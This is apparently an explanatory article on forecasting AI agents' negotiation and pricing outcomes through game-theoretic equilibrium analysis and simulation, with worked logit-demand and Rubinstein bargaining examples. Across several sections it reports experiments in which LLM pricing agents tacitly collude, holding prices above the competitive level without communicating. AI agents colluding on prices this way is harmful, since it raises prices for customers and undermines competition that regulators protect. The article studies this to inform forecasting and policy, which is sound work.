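# Forecasting how AI agents will bargain, compete or collude: equilibrium analysis and simulation

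## What is being forecast, and the ideas a forecast needs

Firms and individuals have begun to let AI agents set prices and negotiate deals for them, and the other party is sometimes an AI agent too. The two main ways to forecast what happens when such agents meet are equilibrium analysis and simulation. Equilibrium analysis comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The forecaster describes the situation as a game and solves for the outcomes in which no participant would do better by changing only its own decision. In a simulation, the forecaster puts the agents into an artificial market or negotiation and records what they do.

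A typical pricing question is what price two AI agents will settle on after a few hundred rounds, when each sets the price for one of two firms selling similar products. The agents see each other's past prices but cannot exchange messages. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment with this set-up, using 300 rounds per run.

In a typical contract problem, a buyer and a seller each send an agent to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is, so demand is the buyer's private information. The question is how the two agents will divide the gain. Liang and Xu (2026) studied this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine language models in 9,840 negotiations.

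"Gain" here means surplus. If the goods cost the seller $60 to make and would earn the buyer $100, a deal creates a surplus of $40, whatever the payment. A payment of $75 gives the buyer $25 of that surplus, or 62.5%, and the seller $15. If the talks fail, each side gets its outside option, which is zero in this example.

### Who already delegates

Supplier negotiation is the clearest case. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to settle payment terms and price discounts across its supplier network, in categories that its staff could not practically handle by hand, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). The shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, and the terms they reach are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). An older Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost,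 purchase terms with vendors*, gives Pactum's own figures of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations for Walmart and an average saving of 3%. In the same report, about three quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, which suggests that people negotiated for the suppliers.

The best-documented cases with AI on both sides are still demonstrations and contests. Liang and Xu mention Project Deal, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf, and a competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. But consumers are getting their own agents. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported that Walmart has introduced tools that let a customer's AI agent shop and complete the purchase.

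Airlines delegate pricing less completely. Carriers from Delta to Virgin Atlantic are replacing rules of thumb, such as raising fares by 20% once a flight is a quarter full, with AI tools that reprice seats continuously (Constantin, 2026, *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*). At Delta, a system from Fetcherr set about 3% of fares in July 2025, according to Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025). In a letter to three US senators, Delta (2025) called the system a decision-support tool whose recommendations its analysts oversee and adjust, and listed competitors' offers among the influences on its prices. A forecast of Delta's fares would therefore have to cover the analysts as well as the software. Software vendors offer online retailers a similar arrangement, with ready-made designs for merchant agents that prepare price changes for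 a human operator to approve (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

Fetcherr also works with Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and Azul, among others, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. This matters to a forecaster because many experiments use self-play, in which all players are copies of the same agent, and that setup is more realistic when competing firms buy from one vendor.

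### One pricing game, played once and then repeatedly

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs, which assign each player a number for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's full rule for choosing its actions, which may involve chance.

The two firms' pricing problem fits into four cells if each firm has only two prices to choose from. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reduce it in this way. They and Fish and colleagues run their agents in essentially the same artificial market, where a unit costs $1 to supply. The price that maximises the two firms' joint profit there is about $1.92. If each firm looks only to its own profit in the current round, both end up at about $1.47. Putting these two prices into the market's demand formula, at the scale that Fish and colleagues use, gives these profits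 per round, to the nearest dollar:

| | Seller B holds at $1.92 | Seller B undercuts to $1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seller A holds at $1.92** | A earns 34, B earns 34 | A earns 12, B earns 37 |
| **Seller A undercuts to $1.47** | A earns 37, B earns 12 | A earns 22, B earns 22 |

If B holds, A earns 34 by holding and 37 by undercutting. If B undercuts, A earns 12 by holding and 22 by undercutting. Undercutting is therefore A's best response (the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the other player does) in either case, and the same is true for B. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only Nash equilibrium here is the bottom right cell, where both sellers undercut. Both would earn more in the top left cell, at 34 each, but either could then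 gain 3 by undercutting alone.

The competitive price is the equilibrium price when the game is played once, here $1.47, and any price above it is supracompetitive. The competitive price is still 47 cents above cost because customers do not see the two products as perfect substitutes, so a small price cut does not win every customer.

Real sellers meet again the next day. In a repeated game, the same players play many times, and their strategies can react to what happened before. Suppose both sellers hold at $1.92 until either one undercuts, then charge $1.47 forever. An undercutter now gains 3 in the current round and loses 12 (the difference between 34 and 22) in every later one. Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. The future losses are worth 12δ/(1 − δ) today. Holding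 is at least as good as undercutting when this is at least 3, which means δ ≥ 0.2.

Keppo and colleagues give the general form of the threshold, which both sellers have to reach. It is the one-round gain from undercutting divided by the gap between the undercutter's profit and the competitive profit, which in the table is (37 − 34)/(37 − 22) = 0.2. The figure is this low partly because the sellers are restricted to two prices. A seller who could undercut to any price would choose about $1.66 and earn 41, and the threshold would rise to a little under 0.4, which still requires little patience.

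Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers, without any agreement or message, keep prices above the competitive level only because each expects the other to react to its prices. The term describes a pricing pattern, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

Repetition makes holding a price possible but does not guarantee it. Undercutting in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the sellers are. When they are patient, holding at $1.60 or at $1.80 is also an equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues conclude that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes can last but does not predict which of them a particular pair of sellers will reach.

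### What changes when the player is a language model

An LLM agent is a large language model that has a goal, information and the power to act, which here means setting prices or making and accepting offers. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. The model only turns text into text, so the rest of the agent is software that determines what text the model receives and how its output is used.

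In Fish and colleagues' pricing agent, for example, the software sends the model a new prompt every round. The prompt begins with the task, which is to choose prices and put the user's long-run profit above everything else. It then gives the unit cost, wording to discourage prices above a certain ceiling, and both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds. It doesn't include a demand formula or any hint that the competitor is a computer. It ends with instructions for the model to explain its reasoning, write down plans and insights for the next round, and set a price.

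The plans and insights serve as memory, since the model retains nothing between calls. Without them, an agent that decided in round 40 to test a higher price for five rounds would have the higher price in its history in round 41, but no record of the plan to test it. Memory of this sort has since become standard in LLM agents.

Older pricing algorithms have their payoff built in. Q-learning, the method in much of the earlier research, tries out prices, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns which price earns the most in which circumstances. An LLM agent has no built-in payoff, as Bichler and colleagues point out; its objective is a sentence in the prompt. An LLM agent is practical because it is already trained on a vast body of text and can start pricing at once, whereas Q-learning needs a long and costly training period. And a firm that does not know its own demand curve could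 hardly write down its payoff function, but it can easily ask for long-run profit.

A goal stated in a sentence leaves room for interpretation, which is a drawback for the forecaster. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that gave the same profit goal and differed only in a few lines of further advice, and the agents settled on clearly different prices in the same market. The payoff table was the same for both prompts, so an equilibrium forecast based on it would have been the same too.

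The prompt can also set an LLM agent's patience. Keppo and colleagues, for example, write the discount factor into it. Liang and Xu separate the principal's economic patience, meaning how much it actually loses from delay, from the agent's strategic patience, meaning the discount factor in its instructions. The two can differ, as when a firm that needs a quick deal uses a patient agent to negotiate. Classical bargaining theory uses one number for both, so a forecaster modeling LLM agents has to ask which kind of patience belongs in the model. More generally, play depends on the agent's deployment settings: the prompt, the memory, the data it sees, the form of its actions and how often it acts.

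### What goes into each method and what comes out

Equilibrium analysis needs the payoffs, the rules (who moves when, and who knows what) and an assumption about rationality. The usual assumption is that each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies and chooses the strategy that maximizes its own payoff. The result is a set of one or more stable outcomes, sometimes very many. The analysis does not consider how the players work internally. Kovařík and colleagues remark that game theory does not, in principle, depend on whether its players are people, firms, countries or AI agents.

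Because the analysis does not depend on which model is playing, the pricing table will apply to next year's models as much as to this year's. The threshold calculation also shows which payoffs would have to change for holding to become harder. But leaving out the differences between agents is also the method's main weakness. If an agent pursues something other than the profits in the table, or misjudges its rival, the forecast can be wrong even if the algebra is right.

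Simulation needs the agents themselves, with their deployment settings, and an environment that turns their actions into sales, profits or signed contracts. It needs no assumption that the agents are rational. What comes out is a distribution of observed outcomes, because language models respond with some randomness and two runs from the same starting point can end at different prices. Fish and colleagues made 21 runs for each of their two prompts. Keppo and colleagues made 10 for each condition, and a full run of 1,000 rounds took them two to three days of computing. (Kovařík and colleagues use the word "simulation" for something else, namely one player running a copy of another in order to predict it.)

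A simulation still depends on modelling. Somebody has to supply the demand formula, and if it is wrong for the market, both the simulated and the equilibrium prices will be wrong. The results are also specific to the agents and settings simulated, and nobody can run every combination. Keppo and colleagues use a theoretical model to choose which differences between sellers ought to matter, such as patience and access to data, and then run experiments to check whether they do.

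### Four kinds of forecast

Someone forecasting how AI agents will bargain or set prices can predict the level of an outcome, the direction in which it will change, how the agents will rank, or a failure. Success at predicting one of these is weak evidence of success at predicting another.

A level is a number, such as a price, the buyer's share of the surplus, or the number of rounds until agreement. For pricing, researchers often use the collusion index, which scales average profit from 0 (the competitive profit) to 1 (the joint monopoly profit). In the table above, an average profit of 28 would score 0.5. Levels are easy to check but hard to predict correctly. Liang and Xu's equilibrium benchmark for the contract question was agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the LLM agents took 2.98. In Keppo and colleagues' market, two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts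 settled at $1.80 on average. Sellers that patient can sustain any price from $1.47 to $1.92, so the theory was consistent with the result but did not predict it.

A more modest forecast predicts only the direction of a change. Keppo and colleagues' model implies that replacing one of two patient sellers with one who cares only about the current round should undermine high prices. In the experiments, the average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it. Taken literally, the two-price model implies a fall to the competitive price of $1.47, but the average fell only to $1.62, so the model was right only about the direction. That may well be enough for a competition authority that wants to know whether a rule on data sharing would raise or lower prices.

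Rankings put agents in order, for example by how much each earns as a seller or how good its terms are as a buyer. Equilibrium analysis offers little help with ranking, because it treats two agents with the same payoffs and information as the same player. In simulation, such agents can differ a great deal. When copies of one model negotiated with each other in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that four providers' cheapest models, placed in a single pricing market, differed widely in strategic disposition despite roughly equal capability. Rankings also need not follow general ability. Qwen's flagship, a highly capable model, was the weakest seller when Liang and Xu matched it with other providers' models.

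A failure is an outcome that competent agents should avoid, such as a deal on which one party loses money. Equilibrium analysis rules out loss-making deals because a player that maximises its payoff would take its outside option instead. Liang and Xu's weakest tier of models accepted such deals in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagship models in 0.0%. A forecaster relying only on the equilibrium would have predicted zero for all three tiers and been badly wrong about the weakest. Even with flagship models, a firm that negotiates with thousands of suppliers can run into losses that are too rare to show up in an experiment of this size.

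## Writing down the game and solving it

To make an equilibrium forecast, the analyst first writes down the players, actions, information, timing and payoffs. The analyst then picks a solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which strategies count as stable. Nash equilibrium is enough when everyone acts once and at the same time. Negotiations need stricter rules, because offers follow one another and each side often has private information. These are the entries for the three games worked through below:

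| | Pricing | Bargaining, valuations known | Bargaining, valuations private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Players** | Two or more sellers | A buyer and a seller | A buyer and a seller |
| **Actions** | Set a price | Make an offer; accept or reject one | Make an offer; accept or reject one |
| **Information** | Everyone knows costs and demand | Both know both valuations and both discount factors | Each knows its own valuation and the odds on the other's |
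| **Timing** | All at once, one round | In turns, until someone accepts | Several rounds, or one exchange of offers |
| **Payoffs** | Margin times sales | Share of the surplus, less if the deal comes late | Own gain from the deal, less if it comes late |
| **Solution concept** | Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium |

After solving a game, the analyst can change one input and solve it again. The difference between the two solutions predicts the direction in which that change will move the outcome.

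### A pricing game with logit demand

The pricing table in the previous section rests on a model that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used to study Q-learning. Each customer buys from one of the sellers or buys nothing. If seller i charges pᵢ, its share of the customers is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

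where the sum runs over all sellers, including i. The quality of each product is a, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀, and μ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. Economists call this logit demand, and they have fitted it to many real industries. The standard values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, with a unit cost c of $1. Profit is the margin times the share, πᵢ = (pᵢ − c)qᵢ. (Fish and colleagues multiply sales by 100 so that the numbers look natural to a language model, which is why profits of 0.22 and 0.34 appeared earlier as 22 and 34.)

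The differentiation parameter μ has a large effect on how sales are split between sellers. A seller that is 10 cents cheaper than its rival sells about 1.5 times as much as the rival when μ is 0.25, and more than seven times as much when μ is 0.05.

A seller that raises its price slightly earns more from every customer it keeps but loses some customers altogether. Under logit demand it loses them at the rate qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/μ. The best response is the price at which the gain and the loss cancel out:

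pᵢ = c + μ/(1 − qᵢ)

At a Nash equilibrium, this condition holds for every seller at once. The share on the right-hand side depends on the prices, so there is no simple formula for the equilibrium, but iterated best response, the method used in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, finds it quickly. Suppose seller B charges $1.92. Seller A's best response is $1.66, B's best response to that is $1.55, and A's next is $1.51. The prices continue through $1.49 and $1.48 and settle at $1.47. Each seller then serves 47% of the customers, and 6% buy nothing. These values satisfy the condition, since 1 + 0.25/(1 − 0.47) is 1.47.

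The joint monopoly price is what a single owner of all the products would charge. That owner does not mind if a customer switches from one of its products to another, and loses only the customers who stop buying. The condition is therefore the same as before, with the sellers' combined share in place of the single share: p = c + μ/(1 − nq) for n sellers. The benchmarks for two and four sellers are:

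| | Competitive price | Profit per seller | Monopoly price | Profit per seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two sellers** | $1.473 | 0.223 | $1.925 | 0.337 |
| **Four sellers** | $1.331 | 0.082 | $2.054 | 0.201 |

Papers give the two-seller monopoly price as either $1.92 or $1.93, depending on how they round. Going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price, but it raises the monopoly price because fewer customers are close to buying nothing when four products are on offer. The incentive to undercut also grows. In the four-seller market of *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08.

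When the products are identical, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, $1, and profits to zero. If both charge more than cost, either can undercut the other by a cent and take the whole market, so no higher price is stable, except perhaps one a cent or two above cost if prices move in whole cents. Calvano and colleagues point out that identical goods are the limit of the logit model as μ goes to 0. With two sellers, the competitive price is already down to $1.10 at μ = 0.05, while the monopoly price is still about $1.89. A forecaster who misjudges how interchangeable two products are will therefore get the competitive price badly wrong, even if they know the costs exactly.

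If the unit cost rises by 10 cents for both sellers, the competitive price rises by 9 cents, but the joint monopoly price rises by less than 3. The size of the price response therefore gives some evidence of whether the sellers are pricing competitively or as a joint monopoly. These figures depend on logit demand, and another demand curve could change which price rises more.

### The collusion index

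With π̄ for the average profit per seller, πᴺ for the competitive profit and πᴹ for the monopoly profit, the collusion index is

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning algorithms scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the two-seller market, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

The index measures gains in profit, which are not proportional to increases in price. Two sellers who both charge $1.70 are halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they earn about 0.304 each, which gives an index of 0.71. Joint profit is nearly flat around its peak, so the last few cents before the monopoly price add very little profit. Reading an index of 0.7 as 70% of the way to the monopoly price therefore overestimates prices.

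The index can also be negative, either because prices are below the competitive level or because they are so high that customers stop buying. If all four sellers in the larger market charge $2.80, the index is about −0.15, even though the price is 75 cents above the monopoly level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* therefore also reports a price index, calculated in the same way but from prices instead of profits. In this example it would be about 2, which shows that the sellers are not competing.

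### Bargaining when both sides know what is at stake

Nash equilibrium rules out almost nothing in a negotiation, where the parties move in turns. Suppose the goods cost the seller $60 and are worth $100 to the buyer. If the buyer plans to refuse every price above $64 and the seller plans to refuse every price below it, neither gains by changing its plan alone, so a deal at $64 is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every other price between $60 and $100.

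But the buyer's plan includes a threat the buyer would not want to carry out. Suppose the seller asks for $66 and the buyer's discount factor is 0.9. Accepting gives the buyer $34. Refusing and getting the deal at $64 one round later is worth 0.9 × 36, or $32.40, so a rational buyer would accept. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses to each other from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) give the same reason for using it, which is that an opponent can dismiss a "final offer" as bombast unless walking away would be in the speaker's interest.

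Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, applied this concept to two players dividing a surplus of 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 either accepts it or makes a counteroffer one round later. They alternate offers until one is accepted, with no limit on the number of rounds. Their discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂.

Let x be the share that player 1 gets when it is player 1's turn to propose, and y the share that player 2 gets when it is player 2's turn. Player 2 will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting a round and then getting y, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 has no reason to offer more than that, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, 1 − y = δ₁x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

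x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

This shows that an equilibrium exists. To show that there is no other, Binmore and colleagues use an argument by Shaked and Sutton. Let m be the smallest share that player 1 gets as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and M the largest share that player 2 gets as proposer. Player 2 can get at most δ₂M by refusing, so m is at least 1 − δ₂M. When player 2 proposes, it must leave player 1 at least δ₁m, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Together, these bounds imply that m is at least the value of x in the formula. The same argument with smallest and largest swapped shows that player 1's largest share is at most x, so x is the only share player 1 can get as proposer in equilibrium.

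If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53% of the surplus. In the example, a seller who proposes first would get a price of about $81. If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.95 and the other player 0.8, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.24, or 83%, and the seller's price would be about $93. The patient player still gets 79% if the impatient one proposes first, so going first matters much less than patience here.

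The forecast is precise in that the players agree immediately, and only patience and the order of moves affect the split. But small changes to the rules can change it completely. Suppose delay costs each player a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage. Rubinstein showed that the first proposer then takes the entire surplus if its cost per round is lower than the other player's. If its cost is higher, Binmore and colleagues report, it gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost. A firm that pays a small fee for each message its agent sends is arguably closer to this case than to percentage discounting.

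Equilibrium analysis also fails to single out one division when the players split a dollar in whole cents and both discount factors are above 0.99, because every possible division is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues judged that this would rarely matter in practice, since people seldom distinguish levels of patience that finely. That judgement is less safe for software agents that exchange offers within seconds, because their principals lose almost nothing by waiting another round.

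### A shortcut, and what outside options do to it

Forecasters often do not know the order of offers, or the parties may have no fixed order. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution does not model the bargaining procedure. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, measured from what each gets if they never agree. In the example, the solution is a price of $80, where the product is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 10 × 30 = 300 at $90.

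Nash derived the product rule from four requirements: the parties leave no gain unused, parties in identical positions get identical results, the units used to measure payoffs don't affect the outcome, and removing a deal the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the one they choose. None of these requirements refers to who speaks first or how long the talks last.

The two approaches are closely related. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the alternating-offers result approaches Nash's solution as the loss from one more round becomes negligible, provided the analyst chooses the right payoffs and the right disagreement point. With discount factors of 0.99, for example, the first proposer gets 50.3%. If one side is more patient, the limit is a weighted version of Nash's solution that favours that side. The economist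 Rasmusen derives the even split from a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and therefore less reason to be tough. In a variant where breakdown only means delay, the split is exactly even and some delay remains in equilibrium.

An outside option is easy to mistake for the disagreement point. In the alternating-offers model, it changes the price only if it is worth more to a party than the deal they would otherwise reach. Suppose the talks would otherwise end at $80, and another customer would pay the seller $75, for a gain of $15. Leaving for $75 is an empty threat, so the price stays at $80. If the other customer would pay $90, the buyer has to match it, and the price is $90. Treating the outside option as the disagreement point and splitting the remaining surplus would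 give the wrong price in both cases: $87.50 in the first, where $25 of surplus remains, and $95 in the second.

*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the two predictions against each other in the laboratory, and the strategic one performed well by comparison. This evidence favours ignoring an outside option unless the party would actually use it. The same prediction can be tested on AI negotiators. Giving a seller's agent a better alternative should not change the outcome until that alternative exceeds what the agent would have obtained anyway.

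This result also depends on the assumption that a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Shaked, modelled on quick telephone deals, in which a player can leave after the other side refuses its own offer. This variant has several equilibria, and the other side believes the threat that an offer is final in only some of them. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, find a similar range of outcomes when they model the second buyer as a player instead of a fixed sum. With buyers who value the goods at $100 and $90, very patient players can agree on any price from $80 to $100, sometimes only after costly delay.

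### When valuations are private

Everything so far assumes that each side knows the other's valuation. If they don't, the description of the game must also include each player's beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to the other's possible valuations. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's strategy is optimal from every point onwards given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

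A small example shows how this produces delay. The seller's cost is $60. The buyer's valuation is $100 with probability 55% and $80 with probability 45%, and only the buyer knows which. The seller can make two offers, one per round, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.8. In equilibrium the seller opens at $84. A buyer who values the goods at $100 accepts, because a gain of $16 now is worth as much as a gain of $20 next round, when the price would be $80. A buyer who values them at $80 refuses. The seller infers from the refusal that the valuation is $80 and offers $80 in the second round, which the buyer accepts.

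Economists call this screening. The seller's expected gain is 0.55 × 24 + 0.45 × 0.8 × 20, or $20.40, slightly more than the $20 from offering $80 at once. But screening wastes a round in 45% of negotiations, even though both players are fully rational and a deal is worthwhile every time. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) describes the general pattern, in which buyers with high valuations trade early at high prices, and holding out is a credible signal of a low valuation because it is costly. An equilibrium benchmark can therefore involve more than one round, as it did in Liang and Xu's contract problem.

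When the informed party also makes offers, the forecast usually becomes much less precise. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an offer that should never occur in equilibrium, so the analyst may assume any belief about the player who made it. Suppose the seller takes any unexpected offer as proof that the buyer is desperate. The buyer then avoids unexpected offers, so almost any pattern of play can be stable. Ausubel and colleagues note that this happens even when the number of rounds is limited.

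Some conclusions hold for every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the best known of these, for one risk-neutral buyer and one risk-neutral seller. Their valuations are independent, and each can lie anywhere within a range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Both parties can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the goods change hands exactly when the buyer values them more than the seller does.

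The proof covers all procedures at once. Whatever the rules, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations in confidence, work out what each would have done in equilibrium, and carry out the result. Honest reports would then be an equilibrium, so it is enough to show that no mediator can both get honest reports and complete every worthwhile trade. A seller gains by overstating its valuation and a buyer by understating it. To remove this incentive, the mediator has to let each of them receive, in effect, the whole gain from their trade, minus at most a fixed fee. The mediator would therefore have to pay out twice the gain that the trade creates, and fees large enough to cover the difference would drive away the traders who expect to gain least.

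For example, if both valuations are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, completing every worthwhile trade would require a subsidy of about $16.70 per negotiation, which equals the entire average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the most efficient procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It misses nearly 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still realise 84% of the possible gains.

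A simple procedure achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its valuation plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its own plus $8.33. A seller with a valuation of $50 then asks for $58.33 and a buyer with a valuation of $70 offers $55, so they don't trade, although a trade would have produced a gain of $20. Ausubel and colleagues object that both parties can now work out each other's valuations and see that a deal was possible. Real negotiators would probably keep talking, and if they expected to, they would have made different first offers.

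The conditions matter, and a forecaster should check them before predicting failed deals:

- If every possible buyer values the goods more than every possible seller, a fixed price in between completes every trade.
- If the uncertainty is about patience and not about valuations, a fixed price again works.
- If the valuations are correlated, full efficiency may be possible. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that it can also be possible when a party's wealth affects how much it would pay.
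- If there are many buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks quickly, roughly with the square of their number.

The conditions are plausible when a firm negotiates with a single supplier about a custom part, but the theorem gives little reason to expect failures when dozens of traders on each side deal in standard goods.

### Where the written game and the agents part ways

With LLM agents, the hardest step is working out what the agent is pursuing, which comes before any of this algebra. The analyst can usually calculate the principal's payoff, but Fish and colleagues describe the "intentions" of language models as largely uninterpretable, even to their developers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs, with an infinite loss for a buyer who pays more than its limit or a seller who accepts less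 than its limit. Yet the paper reports that frontier models sometimes accept such deals, as did the weaker models in Liang and Xu's experiments.

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had the same problem with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now several generations old. In early runs, the agents sometimes treated their minimum acceptable price as a target and compromised on it. The researchers repeated in the prompt that the minimum was absolute, and the behaviour almost disappeared. They were adjusting the agents to fit the game's payoffs, which a forecaster can't do with somebody else's deployed agent.

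Actions are also hard to define when agents negotiate in ordinary language. If an agent writes that similar items sell for around $80, it may be making an offer, suggesting a price tentatively or citing the market. Bergemann and colleagues resolve this by giving agents separate tools for binding offers and for messages, so software can record every offer and acceptance without interpreting any text. This makes the game well defined, but the forecast applies to agents that use such tools. If the deployed agents bargain by e-mail, somebody still has to decide which sentences bind the principal.

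A game's description can also omit the players' starting beliefs. Deng and colleagues ran negotiations in which neither agent knew anything about the other's valuation, which is realistic. They point out that this is not a well-defined game, because perfect Bayesian equilibrium needs starting beliefs and the agents received none. The agents closed about 92% of the worthwhile deals, more than theory allows in related games. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose theorem limits the deals closed by players who shade their offers optimally. Agents that shade less can close more deals, but their principals may get worse terms. Bergemann and colleagues found the opposite trade-off when they fine-tuned small models on negotiation transcripts. The training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals.

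Finally, the bargaining formula and any forecast of repeated pricing both depend on the discount factor. In Q-learning, it is at least an explicit number in the algorithm, but even there, changing it can have effects that the theory doesn't include. Calvano and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the collusion index from over 0.8 to 0.16, as expected. Lowering it further raised the index slightly, which they attribute to the discount factor also affecting how fast the algorithm learns.

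An LLM agent's prompt may describe patience without giving a number. Deng and colleagues told one pair of agents to be patient and another that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, then used Rubinstein's formula to infer discount factors from the agreed prices. They got 0.59 for the patient pair and 0.28 for the busy pair. The seller's share stayed roughly constant across large surpluses, as the formula predicts, but sellers who simply open high could produce the same pattern. Deng and colleagues only matched agents with equal patience, so a stronger test would pair a patient agent with a busy one. If the discount factors do measure patience, a patient seller who opens against a busy buyer should get about 86% of the surplus, and a busy seller who opens against a patient buyer should get about 49%.

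## Narrowing the forecast when many outcomes are equilibria

Patience affects repeated pricing as well as bargaining: it determines which prices can last, just as it determines how two parties divide a surplus. The two sellers who hold at $1.92 until one of them undercuts, and then charge $1.47 forever, are playing a grim trigger strategy. How patient they have to be depends on three profits per round: H, which a seller earns while everybody holds; D, which it earns by undercutting while the others hold; and N, the competitive profit.

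### How much patience a high price needs

In these symbols, the condition from the two-price example is

δ ≥ (D − H)/(D − N)

Above this threshold, the strategy is also subgame-perfect. The threat to charge $1.47 forever is credible because no other price earns more against a rival who also charges $1.47.

When sellers can set any price, the best undercut in the two-seller logit market wins 62% of the customers, and the threshold is (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229), or 0.39. The table extends this to more sellers. Its figures are new calculations from the demand formula, though Calvano and colleagues also put the two-seller threshold at about 40%.

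| Sellers | Monopoly price | Best undercut | H | D | N | Threshold for δ | Threshold if products are identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2** | $1.925 | $1.66 | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| **3** | $2.000 | $1.62 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| **4** | $2.054 | $1.61 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.082 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| **10** | $2.233 | $1.56 | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.028 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

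Each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the joint profit, but a seller that undercuts the others still takes most of the market, so sellers must be more patient to sustain collusion. With identical products, the undercutter takes the whole market, and collusion among n sellers requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n.

Sellers need less patience to sustain a lower target price. Two sellers can hold $1.80 if δ is at least 0.26, $1.70 if it is at least 0.17, and $1.60 if it is at least 0.10. A seller gains almost nothing by undercutting a price just above the competitive level, so sellers that care about the future at all can sustain some increase.

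Firms that reprice often will nearly always pass these tests. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round. The threshold therefore matters mainly when a prompt or a manager's bonus makes the agent less patient than the firm.

It is also a poor guide to price levels. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor of their Q-learning algorithms, profits began to fall well before it reached 0.4. Grim trigger also isn't the most effective strategy. Sellers can punish an undercutter more harshly for a while, by charging less than the competitive price, and restart the punishment if anyone fails to carry it out. This can sustain high prices with less patience, so the thresholds in the table are sufficient but not always necessary.

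### The folk theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin published the standard version of the general result, the folk theorem, in 1986. If the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any average profits that some pattern of prices could produce, provided that each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its profit.

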